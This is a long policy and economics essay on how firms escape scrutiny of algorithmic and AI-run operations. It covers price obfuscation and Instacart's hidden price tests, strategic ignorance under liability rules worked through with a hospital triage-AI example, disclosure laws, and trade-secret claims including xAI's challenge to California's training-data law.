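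Competition did not drive firms to sell the cheap module at a heavy loss and so give back what they earned on upgrades. The Ellisons explain why with invented figures. Suppose the three grades cost a seller $50, $55 and $60. If it prices them at $55, $70 and $80 and sells 30, 30 and 20, it earns $1,000. If it cuts the prices to $49, $64 and $74, sales rise to 300, 70 and 40, but the new customers are mostly bargain hunters who refuse to upgrade. Profit falls to $890 (the Ellisons print $930, an addition error). Undercutting rivals attracts the least profitable customers, so firms stop doing it and average prices stay above cost.

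This study is good evidence that sellers escape fierce price comparison and earn more by complicating what they sell. It is weaker evidence for the double deviation, because these sellers relied more on upgrades than on delay. It also covers a small set of products on one website, and buyers who stayed with the cheapest grade paid close to cost.

The Ellisons cite similar evidence from Seim, Vitorino and Muir, who studied driving schools in Portugal, where schools rarely report prices in a standard form. They estimated that learners would pay about 11% of the price of a course for price transparency, and found that complicated prices left people knowing less about what they would pay. This is awkward for the theory, because a school should then be able to profit by explaining its prices well. The Ellisons suggest one obstacle is that a firm has to be able to advertise its simpler offer cheaply,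 and some customers don't realise how much the complicated one will cost them.

### Instacart's price tests

A firm that sets prices with software can make comparison harder in a new way by showing different prices to different people at the same moment. Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, bought Eversight in 2022 for its price-testing technology. Instacart told retailers that the software could raise sales by 1% to 3%. It also told them that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

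Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how that think tank, Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union tested the system from outside. In September 2025, volunteers joined five sessions, each covering one Safeway or Target store. They put the same 18 to 20 items into their Instacart baskets at the same time, and took screenshots of the prices. Of the 437 people who sent in data, 193 sent records complete enough to use. The researchers found:

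- 74% of the items appeared at more than one price, and some at five.
- For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest.
- Whole baskets differed by about 7% on average. At one Seattle Safeway, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

The researchers then checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart explained who saw which price, and found no meaningful link. That fits Instacart's reply that it assigned shoppers to groups at random and used no personal data in these tests. But Instacart added that food brands might use data on shoppers' behaviour when setting discounts.

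Groundwork Collaborative estimates that these differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That figure is too high for a typical household because it is 7% of a year's groceries, which is the gap between a household that always gets a high price and one that always gets a low price. Each session was a single snapshot, so the screenshots don't show whether families stay in the same group from week to week. They also don't show whether the tests raised or lowered prices. For one box of crackers in Seattle, 62% of testers saw the highest of four prices, which could be the normal price, with discounts for everyone else. But at an Ohio Target, most testers saw one of the two lowest totals.

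One finding resembles the obfuscation models more closely. Every tester at a Washington Safeway could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59, depending on the shopper. That price was no help in judging what the ketchup would cost elsewhere, but it probably affected how good the deal seemed.

The researchers published on 9 December 2025. Over the next two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and Reuters reported that the FTC was investigating. The Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reported that Instacart said on 22 December it was ending the price tests. It kept testing promotions and discounts, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform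 Amid Outrage From Customers*, so a practice like the varying "original" prices might continue.

In the terms of the insurer's sum, publicity greatly increased the cost of silence, and Instacart changed course within a fortnight. The publicity came from three organisations, none of them grocers, that paid to investigate. Most of Instacart's customers didn't know there was anything to be suspicious about, so they did not grow suspicious of its silence as the disclosure models predict.

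Later evidence suggests that shoppers may be too suspicious of some retailers. *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026) describes false claims on social media that Walmart's electronic shelf labels scan shoppers' faces or phones to set individual prices. Walmart's chief executive replied publicly that the company prices "the product, not the person." Researchers who followed one unnamed grocery chain found almost no surge pricing after it installed such labels. Walmart's reply is the kind of voluntary disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom expect from a firm with good news, but shoppers have no easy way to check it.

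### Laws on disclosing algorithmic prices

New York already had a disclosure law when the Instacart study appeared. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires sellers who use personal data to set prices by algorithm to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1,000, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026). The National Retail Federation challenged the law as unconstitutional, and a federal judge dismissed the case (Loeb & Loeb, *Now Enforceable in New York*).

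Groundwork Collaborative points out that the required notice doesn't tell a shopper which data the seller used or whether the data raised or lowered her price, and that it isn't clear what she could do next. The law also doesn't seem to cover what Instacart says it was doing. If the company assigned prices at random, it used no personal data to set them, so it would owe shoppers no notice even though their prices differed by up to 23%.

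In January 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to Instacart. She said that shoppers could reach the page with its disclosures only by clicking on fine print. She also asked for its pricing agreements with retailers and brands and for an explanation of how it chose customers for its price tests. Instacart replied that it believed it was complying fully (Godoy, 2026, *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests*). If James is right about the fine print, Instacart made the required disclosure but slightly obscured it.

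Lawmakers elsewhere have tried other approaches:

- Connecticut's rule, as MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way* described it before the bill became law, makes retailers label a price when automated systems have used personal data to raise it. A shopper who sees the label knows which way the data moved her price.
- Maryland went beyond disclosure. Since 1 October 2026, food retailers and delivery services there may not use personal data to charge a shopper more (Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues (2026), in *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing*, set out the terms).
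- The FTC proposed a policy in August 2026 under which sellers would disclose that a price is personalized, the basis for personalizing it and the types of data involved, according to Genn, DiResta and Williford (2026), in *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing*. The agency's chairman said in the FTC announcement that it has no power to ban the practice in all circumstances.

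In its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), the FTC mentions public concern that businesses could estimate whether a particular consumer is likely to compare prices. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, firms cannot tell informed shoppers from the rest, so the informed ones hold prices down for everybody. A seller whose software could tell them apart would offer low prices only to people who were going to compare prices.

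Ellison and Ellison suggest disclosure rules that would make products easier to compare. Lenders in many places must already state a single annual rate that combines interest and fees. A bank could similarly publish the average customer's total monthly fees instead of a list of thirty charges. The equivalent for a health insurer might be the share of its refusals that independent doctors reverse. Such a figure works only if it covers what people care about and firms cannot easily manipulate it. The Ellisons doubt that regulators will always know a market well enough to design one.

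### Would complexity deter regulators and journalists?

The models and market studies are about buyers. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, delay helps the firm because it makes a shopper stay and buy. A journalist buys nothing, so delay helps the firm only if it makes her give up. Extending the argument to outsiders therefore requires assuming that their time is limited, that a complex operation uses up more of it, and that they respond by dropping the inquiry instead of becoming more suspicious.

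If that step holds, complexity benefits more owners than the shopping model implies. A monopolist gains nothing by making its prices slow to find, but a benefits agency with no competitors may gain much if complexity leads a reporter to abandon a story about its errors.

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 examiner hours a year, and checking an insurer takes 50 hours if its records are clear and 200 if they are confusing. If she wants to find as many faults as she can, she will examine an insurer with confusing records only if she expects to find at least four times as many faults there as at one with clear records. An insurer with twice the usual number of faults would then be better off with confusing records. But if she treats confusing records as a warning sign and examines those firms first, each insurer has a reason to keep its records clear. The arithmetic can't show which of these regulators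 is more realistic.

A regulator who assumes that expensive firms are the most obscure will sometimes be wrong. In Ellison and Wolitzky's example with four firms, 30% of shoppers see every price and adding delay is costly. The firms with the highest prices add the most delay, but firms in the price band just below them add none, and some cheaper firms add a little.

The Instacart case counts against the idea that complexity reliably deters outsiders. The researchers chose the company because it dominates its market, and its hidden tests did not deter them. However, they needed hundreds of volunteers to learn what no single shopper could have seen, and they lost more than half the responses, mostly because of incomplete screenshots and trouble using the app. They could establish only what prices people saw. James had to ask for documents to find out how Instacart chose who saw which prices,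 and she has legal powers that journalists lack.

The FTC also has such powers, but its experience is harder to interpret. In 2024 it ordered eight companies to provide information on tools that set prices using personal data. Its staff reported in January 2025 that firms offering these tools had at least 250 clients, yet Durbin and D'Innocenzio still described the extent of the practice as unclear in October 2026. Complexity may be part of the reason, but Groundwork Collaborative says the Trump administration shelved the investigation, which would explain the uncertainty just as well.

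Cases like Instacart's also probably overstate how often outsiders succeed, because reporters who give up on a story when the records are too hard to follow usually don't publish anything about it. A better test would compare similar firms whose records differ in complexity, and count how many inquiries regulators open into each and how many they finish.

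## Models of liability and the choice not to test

Instead of hiding a fact or burying it in fine print, an owner can avoid learning it. If nobody at a hospital checks whether its AI system sorts urgent patients correctly, the hospital has no error rate to publish, hide or hand to a court. Economists call this *strategic ignorance*, which means choosing not to test or record something because knowing it could hurt the owner. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can make ignorance attractive, because a firm may owe more if it knew about a danger.

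### Negligence and strict liability

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) compares the two main liability rules. Under *strict liability*, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under *negligence*, they pay only if they took less care than the court's standard requires.

In his numerical example, an accident causes harm of 100. Its probability is 15% if the injurer takes no care, 10% with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8% with high care, which costs 6. Adding the cost of care to the expected harm gives 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best for society. A strictly liable firm bears that whole sum and therefore chooses moderate care. Under negligence, with the standard set at moderate care, a firm also chooses moderate care, because it then spends 3 and owes nothing, whereas with no care it would expect to pay 15.

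Under negligence, however, the victims bear the remaining expected harm of 10. A careful firm pays for none of it, so it may do too much of the risky activity. Shavell doubts that courts could correct this, because they would have to know what the activity was worth and how much of it went on in the past. If a dog bites someone, a court can ask whether the dog was on a leash, but can hardly find out how often the owner had walked it before. Testing raises a similar difficulty, because a court can examine how a hospital's system treated one patient, but will have to rely mostly on the hospital's own files to learn whether anyone tested the system two years earlier.

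Most accident law uses negligence and reserves strict liability for unusual dangers such as wild animals and blasting. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) reports that American courts typically apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, such as a mouse in a bottled drink. They mainly apply negligence to design defects, which affect every unit, such as the position of the fuel tank in the Ford Pinto. A fault in an AI model affects every case the system handles, so a court might well treat it as a design defect.

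### The hospital's choice

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which referred patients are urgent. There is a 10% chance that the system has a defect that will cause $100,000 of harm over the coming year. A test costs $2,000 and always finds the defect if there is one. A repair costs $5,000 and removes the defect, but the engineers cannot repair a defect they haven't found.

Without a test, the expected harm is 0.1 × 100 = 10. With a test, the hospital always spends 2 and has a one in ten chance of spending 5 more:

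2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5

Testing therefore costs society 2.5 and prevents expected harm of 10.

If the hospital has to pay only for defects it knew about, it doesn't test, because it owes nothing for defects it hasn't found. It wouldn't test even if the test were free, because finding defects would lead to repair bills averaging 0.5, which it can avoid by not looking.

Under strict liability, the hospital's choice depends on how often victims' claims succeed. A patient has to realise that a delay harmed her, connect it to the system, and win her case. If a share s of the harm leads to successful claims, not testing costs the hospital 10s. It tests only if 10s is more than 2.5, which means more than a quarter of the harm must lead to successful claims. If patients cannot tell that software ranked them, s will be low, and the hospital will have less reason to find out how well the software works.

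| Rule | Cost to the hospital of not testing | Cost of testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only for known defects | 0 | 2.5 | No |
| Strict liability, all victims succeed | 10 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Strict liability, one in five succeeds | 2 | 2.5 | No |
| Negligence with a duty to test, all victims succeed | 10 | 2.5 | Yes |

### What a firm ought to have found out

The last row is based on one of the rules that Shavell (1992) compared in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, describe and extend his results. Strict liability leads firms to learn the right amount and then take the right amount of care, provided that they pay for all the harm they cause. Under negligence, the result depends on what the court expects a firm to know. If the court asks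 what the firm ought to have found out, the firm learns the right amount. If it asks only whether the firm acted sensibly given what it actually knew, the firm may learn too little.

Under this "actual information" rule, a firm compares the cost of the test, plus the care it would take on average after learning the result, with the cost of the care that the court expects from a firm that doesn't know the result. In the example, the court expects no care from a hospital that doesn't know the result, because the hospital could not repair a defect it hadn't found.

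The answer changes if the hospital can take a precaution without testing. Suppose doctors could recheck every referral at a cost of 5. This would prevent expected harm of 10, so a court should expect a hospital that hasn't tested to do it. Not testing then costs the hospital 5 and testing costs 2.5, so it tests. A rule that bases liability on actual knowledge can therefore encourage testing, as long as courts demand expensive precautions from owners who don't know how their systems perform.

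Courts can also require too much testing. Suppose the repair removes only half the harm and the test costs 7. Testing, including any repair, then costs 7.5 on average and prevents expected harm of only 5, so it isn't worth doing. But if the court holds every hospital that doesn't test negligent, such a hospital expects to pay 10 in damages. A hospital that tests and repairs spends 7.5 and owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it tests, and society wastes 2.5. To avoid this, a court should require only tests that were worth their cost, which means estimating how likely a defect seemed before anyone had looked.

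### A duty to publish can reduce testing

A rule requiring owners to publish their test results may not inform outsiders, because an owner can escape the duty by not testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that do not know how harmful their products are and can pay to find out. In the model, customers know the average risk but can't see whether a firm has tested.

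A hypothetical market for hiring tools shows the effect. Half the tools are good and half are bad, and no vendor knows which kind it has. Buyers pay 3 more than the average price for a tool they know is good, and 3 less for one they know is bad. A test costs 1 for half the vendors and 5 for the rest.

If vendors must publish every result, a test is as likely to lower a vendor's price by 3 as to raise it by 3, so nobody pays for one and buyers learn nothing. If publication is voluntary, vendors with the cheap test use it, and those with good results, a quarter of all vendors, publish them. Among the silent vendors, one third have bad results and two thirds never tested, so buyers pay them 1 less than the average price. A test therefore gives a vendor an even chance of moving from 1 below the average price to 3 above it. The average gain is 2, which justifies a test that costs 1 but not one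 that costs 5.

As in Verrecchia's account, silence persists when some sellers have never measured their quality. Polinsky and Shavell show that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and reveals more good results. Mandatory disclosure reveals the bad results of firms that do test, and it spares untested firms the suspicion that they are hiding something. In the hiring example, the tests cost an average of 0.5 per vendor, so voluntary disclosure is worthwhile only if each published result is worth more than 2 to buyers and everyone else combined.

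In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing still has some value to a firm that must publish the results, because the firm can set its price to suit them. If demand is linear, the firm gains half of what society gains from the information.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, had earlier studied firms that can test for free. When everyone knows that tests are free, a silent firm cannot plausibly say that testing was too expensive, so buyers take its silence as a sign of bad results. Under voluntary disclosure, firms therefore test and publish. Under a duty to publish, buyers who trust the law conclude that a silent firm did not test, and they treat it as average. A firm in the hiring market would then gain nothing by testing, and even a slight inconvenience would be enough to stop it. Cheap testing, which AI may well provide, therefore strengthens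 the case against a duty to publish without a duty to test.

These models fit AI-run operations only partly. Under voluntary disclosure, all the extra information that reaches outsiders is good news. The pressure to test comes from suspicious buyers, but job applicants and benefit claimants are not buyers.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms also choose their precautions before they learn the risk, so the model leaves out repairs. If firms repair what they find, extra testing under voluntary disclosure could prevent harm from risks that outsiders never hear about. But a duty to publish gives a firm that has tested a reason to fix the problem before customers see the result. The model doesn't show which effect is larger.

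Polinsky and Shavell find the same mixed result under negligence. Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect, because customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, and the firm's price includes its expected payouts. This argument is less convincing for a patient whose cancer went unnoticed for six months, because money cannot fully compensate her.

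A strictly liable firm may even want to publish bad results if customers can protect themselves and lose their claim to compensation when they don't. The hospital, for example, would gain by telling patients to call if they have heard nothing after two weeks.

An earlier model by Shavell (1994) is more favourable to mandatory disclosure. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, explain that in that model mandatory disclosure produces the best possible outcome, and voluntary disclosure does not, provided that buyer and seller know equally little before the seller investigates. They show that mandatory disclosure loses this advantage when the seller already knows more. Owners of AI systems usually do know more, because engineers who have watched a system for months can often guess what a test would find.

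### What insurance changes

Insurance can lead even a strictly liable owner to prefer not knowing how dangerous its system is, according to Bajtelsmit and Thistle. Suppose a clinic's system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and finding out is free. If the clinic doesn't know, insurance and precautions together cost it 10. If it knows, they cost 2 for a safe system and 16 for a dangerous one. Finding out saves 1 on average, because the clinic can match its precautions to the danger. But it also replaces a certain cost of 10 with a gamble between 2 and 16, which a cautious owner may refuse. An owner with no insurance faces a gamble either way, so it always gains from free information.

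In the model, society can be better off when a risk-averse owner stays ignorant of the risk, because the owner's dislike of risk counts as a social cost and strict liability compensates victims in full. This argument seems weaker for a large company, whose shareholders can spread their money across many firms.

A better insurance policy can remove the problem. The insurer charges safe and dangerous owners the same premium. If an owner discovers a danger and takes extra precautions, the insurer refunds their cost. The clinic then pays 9 whatever it learns, so it is willing to test. An AI liability insurer could use this design if it could see whether owners had tested and what precautions they took.

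Insurance also weakens liability in practice. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims themselves, and that outside company directors had paid with their own money in only thirteen cases in twenty-five years. But insurers can raise premiums after a claim, so policyholders still have some reason to be careful.

### Remedies and their costs

A legal duty to test works even if no victim ever sues, but a regulator has to decide which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and that mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic. An AI system could likewise pass its required test and fail on kinds of patients that the test left out. A uniform duty also wastes money on systems unlikely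 to be faulty. With the hospital's figures, a test is worth its cost only if the chance of a defect is above about 2.1%.

The regulator also needs to know whether the owner tested, and penalties for missing records are meant to reveal this. Suppose the hospital is liable only for known defects and the regulator inspects one hospital in ten. The fine for having no test record must then exceed 25 to make testing cheaper than not testing. Such fines will sometimes punish a hospital that tested but lost its files. More seriously, the hospital could buy a sham test for 0.2 that satisfies the inspector and finds nothing, so the regulator has to judge the quality of the test as well as check that a record exists.

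Higher penalties can also backfire when the owner does know something. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages if he is caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. As the damages or the chance of detection rises, he discloses less often. A likely reason is that the damages go to the buyer, who will therefore pay more when the seller says nothing. If so, a fine paid to the state would avoid the problem.

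Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove what the owner knew, so missing files matter less. One drawback is the cost of litigation. Daughety and Reinganum describe an ideal market in which buyers can see how careful each firm is, and there strict liability adds only legal bills. People affected by AI-run operations rarely have that information, so this result has little bearing on them. The larger problem is that strict liability encourages testing only if enough victims succeed and the owner can pay them. If the hospital's system belonged to a contractor with assets of 20, the contractor could expect to lose at most 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is less than the 2.5 that testing costs, so it would not test even if every victim won. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem.

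A privilege for self-testing would keep an owner's test results out of court. Suppose the hospital has already used its system for a year, so any defect has already caused harm of 100 and would cause another 100 in the coming year if not fixed. Without a test, 30% of victims win their claims. If a test finds the defect, last year's victims can use the result as evidence, and 80% win. If the hospital doesn't test, it expects to pay 3 for each year, or 6 in total. If it tests, it spends 2.5 on the coming year but expects to pay 8 for last year, a total of 10.5, so it doesn't test. With a privilege, it would expect to pay only 3 for last year, so testing would cost 5.5 in total and the hospital would test.

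Last year's victims lose nothing in this case, because without the privilege there would have been no test to help them. But the privilege also covers owners who would have tested anyway. If 60% of victims succeeded without a test, the hospital would test even without a privilege, because not testing would cost it 12. The privilege would then only reduce what last year's victims can expect to recover, from 8 to 6. Outsiders would also learn nothing from the results. Firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model test more when they can keep bad results to themselves, which offers some support for a privilege, but those firms hide the results from customers, not from a court.

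A privilege works badly if owners are liable only for known defects. Nobody could then prove that the hospital knew, so it would owe nothing even if it found the defect and left it in place. A safe harbour, which frees owners that test from some of their liability, also works badly if testing alone is enough to qualify, because the hospital would spend 2 on the test and skip the repair. The safe harbour would have to require the repair too, and a regulator would have to see the test results to check that the hospital had made it.

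## Trade secrecy and gaming as legal reasons for silence

An owner that has tested its system and knows the error rate may still have legal grounds to withhold it. Owners usually argue either that the information is a trade secret or that people would use it to cheat the system. Either reason can be valid, but the owner knows far better than anyone else whether it is valid in a particular case, and the law varies on who gets to check.

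### What a trade secret is

Information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

- Competitors don't generally know it and can't easily find it out.
- It has commercial value because they don't know it.
- Its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

A recipe, a customer list or the weights of an AI model can all qualify as trade secrets. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that companies can claim trade secrecy more easily for specific instructions than for general descriptions, because specific instructions let a rival copy the product. An insurer's exact formula for scoring claims probably qualifies. Its error rate is more doubtful, since a rival who learns that the insurer wrongly refuses 4% of claims doesn't learn how to reproduce the formula.

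Trade-secret law protects the holder against misappropriation, such as theft or a breach of confidence. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a California judge dismissed a suit by Elon Musk's xAI because it had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information. A government that orders a company to publish something has not misappropriated it, so a disclosure mandate can never be an actionable trade-secret violation, as Cofone and Strandburg point out. Owners who resist disclosure have to rely on other rules, such as a privilege in court, an exemption from public-records laws, an exception to data-protection rights or the constitutional protection of property.

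### Why the label favours its holder

A patent office examines an invention before granting a patent, but nobody reviews a trade secret claim until someone disputes it, so a company can call almost anything a secret without first justifying it. In *How private companies reaping taxpayer largesse use trade secrets* (2026), the journalist Miranda Spivack describes a West Virginia water company that handed over a document after a 2014 chemical spill with the utilities commission's toll-free telephone number blacked out and marked highly sensitive.

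Disputing a trade secret label can take years. Jobs to Move America, a labour group, wanted to know whether the bus maker New Flyer was paying the wages it had promised in a $500 million contract with Los Angeles. The group spent more than 18 months in court before it got many of the records. They showed that many workers had earned no more than $17 an hour early in the contract, although New Flyer had promised jobs paying up to nearly $50. The company later paid $7 million to settle a fraud complaint without admitting wrongdoing. In a similar case over New York subway cars, the same group had waited 27 months after oral argument without a ruling. Spivack chose these cases to make a point, so they don't show how often such labels are false.

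Few people challenge trade-secret labels because most of the benefit of disclosure goes to others, which also discourages the owner from disclosing. Suppose a lawsuit would cost a newspaper $60,000, the label has an 80% chance of being invalid, and the story is worth $30,000 to the paper and $500,000 to the public. The newspaper's expected gain is $24,000 before legal costs, so it doesn't sue, even though the public's expected gain is $400,000. If the company had to pay the newspaper's costs whenever its label failed, the newspaper would expect to come out $12,000 ahead and would sue.

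### Who checks the claim

Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) examines criminal trials, where prosecutors may rely on a private company's software. In the Chubbs case of 2015, a California appeals court let the maker of a DNA-analysis program withhold its source code from a man charged with murder. The company invoked an evidentiary privilege, a rule that lets someone keep information out of evidence.

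Wexler, as quoted by Cofone and Strandburg, argued that this privilege protects owners more than trade-secret law does, and that encouraging innovation cannot justify withholding the information altogether. A court can instead issue a protective order that lets the defendant's lawyers and experts study the code but forbids them to share it. This seems right, because a defence expert under such an order is not a competitor, and the defendant may lose his liberty.

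Trade secrecy can also block requests for government records, because the US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. Many courts used to require proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop received through the federal food-stamp programme. The Court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Spivack therefore slightly overstates the change in writing that companies can now simply label information confidential. Still, an owner that wants secrecy can usually meet this test easily, because it will already have kept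 the information private. Vendors make similar secrecy claims when people sue over automated welfare decisions.

European law puts more of the burden of explanation on the system's owner. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In case C-203/22 (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used the personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

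If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs, case by case, the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. A member state can't replace this review with a general rule that trade secrets always prevail. The customer still has to complain for the review to happen.

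### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. The law has no exemption for trade secrets. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

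One of xAI's arguments rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), trade secrets can count as such property. xAI says the law either takes its secrets outright or regulates them so heavily that the effect is the same. To judge the second claim, a court weighs the law's economic damage, its public purpose, and whether the company, when it invested, could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret.

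Hattingh doubts both versions. If xAI has invented a better way of filtering data, it can disclose that it filters data without revealing how. California has also long required disclosures, such as the chemicals in cleaning products, and nobody had a settled right to secrecy about AI training data when xAI began. But Hattingh grants that the public's interest is less obvious here than with food ingredients, and that showing the information only to a regulator might satisfy part of that interest. The law also covers models released since January 2022, whose developers can no longer avoid the duty to disclose by staying out of California.

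Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to block California's training-data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's account too abstract, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. He criticised its "generalizations and hypotheticals" in his order (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026), but saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). An owner asking a court to protect a trade secret has to describe it well enough for the judge to recognise it as one, which is hard to do without revealing some of it. Filing the details under seal could solve much of that problem.

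xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The disclosure duty remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

The appeal also depends on a free speech question. xAI says that California is forcing it to speak and must meet the strictest constitutional test, while the state calls the summaries factual product information. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. The court's decision will affect what later companies can reasonably expect to keep secret. Hattingh notes that early rules therefore matter, because property claims grow stronger as companies come to rely on secrecy.

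Two other state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require frontier developers to disclose how they plan to prevent catastrophic risks. Both exempt trade secrets. The exemption makes the laws easier to defend in court, but it lets developers initially decide what to withhold.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy can let a company recover what it spends on an invention. Suppose a company spends $10 million on a better fraud screen and earns an extra $4 million a year until rivals copy it. If it had to publish the method on the first day, it might never build the screen. But it recovers its money in two and a half years, ignoring interest, so it would still profit if it had to publish after four years. Publishing the screen's error rate on the first day would probably cost it little.

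Ordinary trade secrets tend not to last, because rivals may take a product apart or invent the same thing independently. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this limit often doesn't apply to decision systems. A rival can buy a drink and analyse it, but it can't buy an insurer's decisions, which are spread over thousands of patients. The insurer may also have collected its data as a by-product of its business, so a system that was cheap for it to build can be nearly impossible for rivals to copy.

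The argument that secrecy encourages invention is weaker still when a public agency builds its own system, since taxpayers have already paid for it, or when a contract for a custom system covers the development cost. It is stronger for products sold to many customers. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies turn to trade-secret suits partly because other intellectual property law gives AI technology fairly weak protection.

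The other defence of secrecy is that disclosure would help people game the system. Publishing the rules for choosing which tax returns to audit would help tax cheats, and the exemption for law-enforcement methods in US public-records law covers some information of this kind. Uber drivers have used online groups to coordinate against the company's software, and Uber had to keep closing the loopholes.

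Much of a system is safe from gaming, however. Cofone and Strandburg point out that nobody can game its objective, its training data or the type of model, because the designer controls them. An applicant can't change her age or a past conviction either. For things that people can change, the risk of gaming depends on the quality of the rule. A charity that hires anyone who has volunteered for ten hours will attract people who volunteered only to get the job. If it asks for ten hours a week over five years, few people will volunteer for that reason alone.

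Accurate rules can occasionally be easy to game, and in such cases secrecy protects the public. If police identify gang members by watching who enters a hideout, the method may work very well until the gang learns of it and moves. The gang can move whenever it likes because the link between the hideout and membership is accidental.

Disclosure can also help people correct mistakes. If a hiring tool wrongly marks down CVs that mention a women's club, an applicant who knows this can delete the line and get the interview she deserves.

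### Cofone and Strandburg's test

Cofone and Strandburg treat the organisations that make these decisions as agents of the public. An agent acts for someone else, the principal, and may serve itself when the principal can't see what it is doing. This is a familiar way to describe a government agency. They extend it to private employers, lenders and landlords because the law gives them public duties, such as not discriminating. That extension is debatable, and they leave open how far the duties should go.

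An agent that nobody can observe may put too little effort into accuracy, and may work hardest on avoiding the mistakes that people notice. An official who releases a defendant before trial gets the blame if the defendant commits a crime, but hardly anyone notices a defendant who was kept in jail for no reason. The organisation with these incentives also decides whether outsiders can examine its work.

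Their test starts with an *error profile*, which records how often a system makes each kind of mistake and for which groups. They count a decision as positive if it benefits the person concerned, so a false positive is an undeserved benefit and a false negative is an undeserved refusal. An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. In their example, a system that is wrong 10% of the time overall is wrong for 3% of one group and 35% of another, which is possible if the second group makes up about 22% of the people.

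Two groups can also have the same error rate and be treated very differently. This invented case has 1,000 treatment requests from each group, of which the insurer should approve 800:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 20 | 80 |
| Wrongly approved | 80 | 20 |
| Total error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of deserving patients refused | 2.5% | 10% |

Cofone and Strandburg cite COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

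They would require owners of important systems to publish the error profile and the distribution of decisions across groups. A suspicious pattern would create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the owner could rebut by justifying the pattern. It may have a good justification. Wrongly denying food stamps to a hungry family is worse than wrongly granting them, so a benefits system should lean toward approval. The pattern also affects how seriously to take the owner's reasons for silence:

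| Error profile | Is self-serving design likely? | Claim that secrecy rewards invention | Claim that people would game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors for any group | Not very | Strongest here, but not for unlimited secrecy | Weak unless the owner can show an accidental link, like the hideout |
| Many errors of both kinds | Yes, so the owner must justify using it | Very weak | Very weak |
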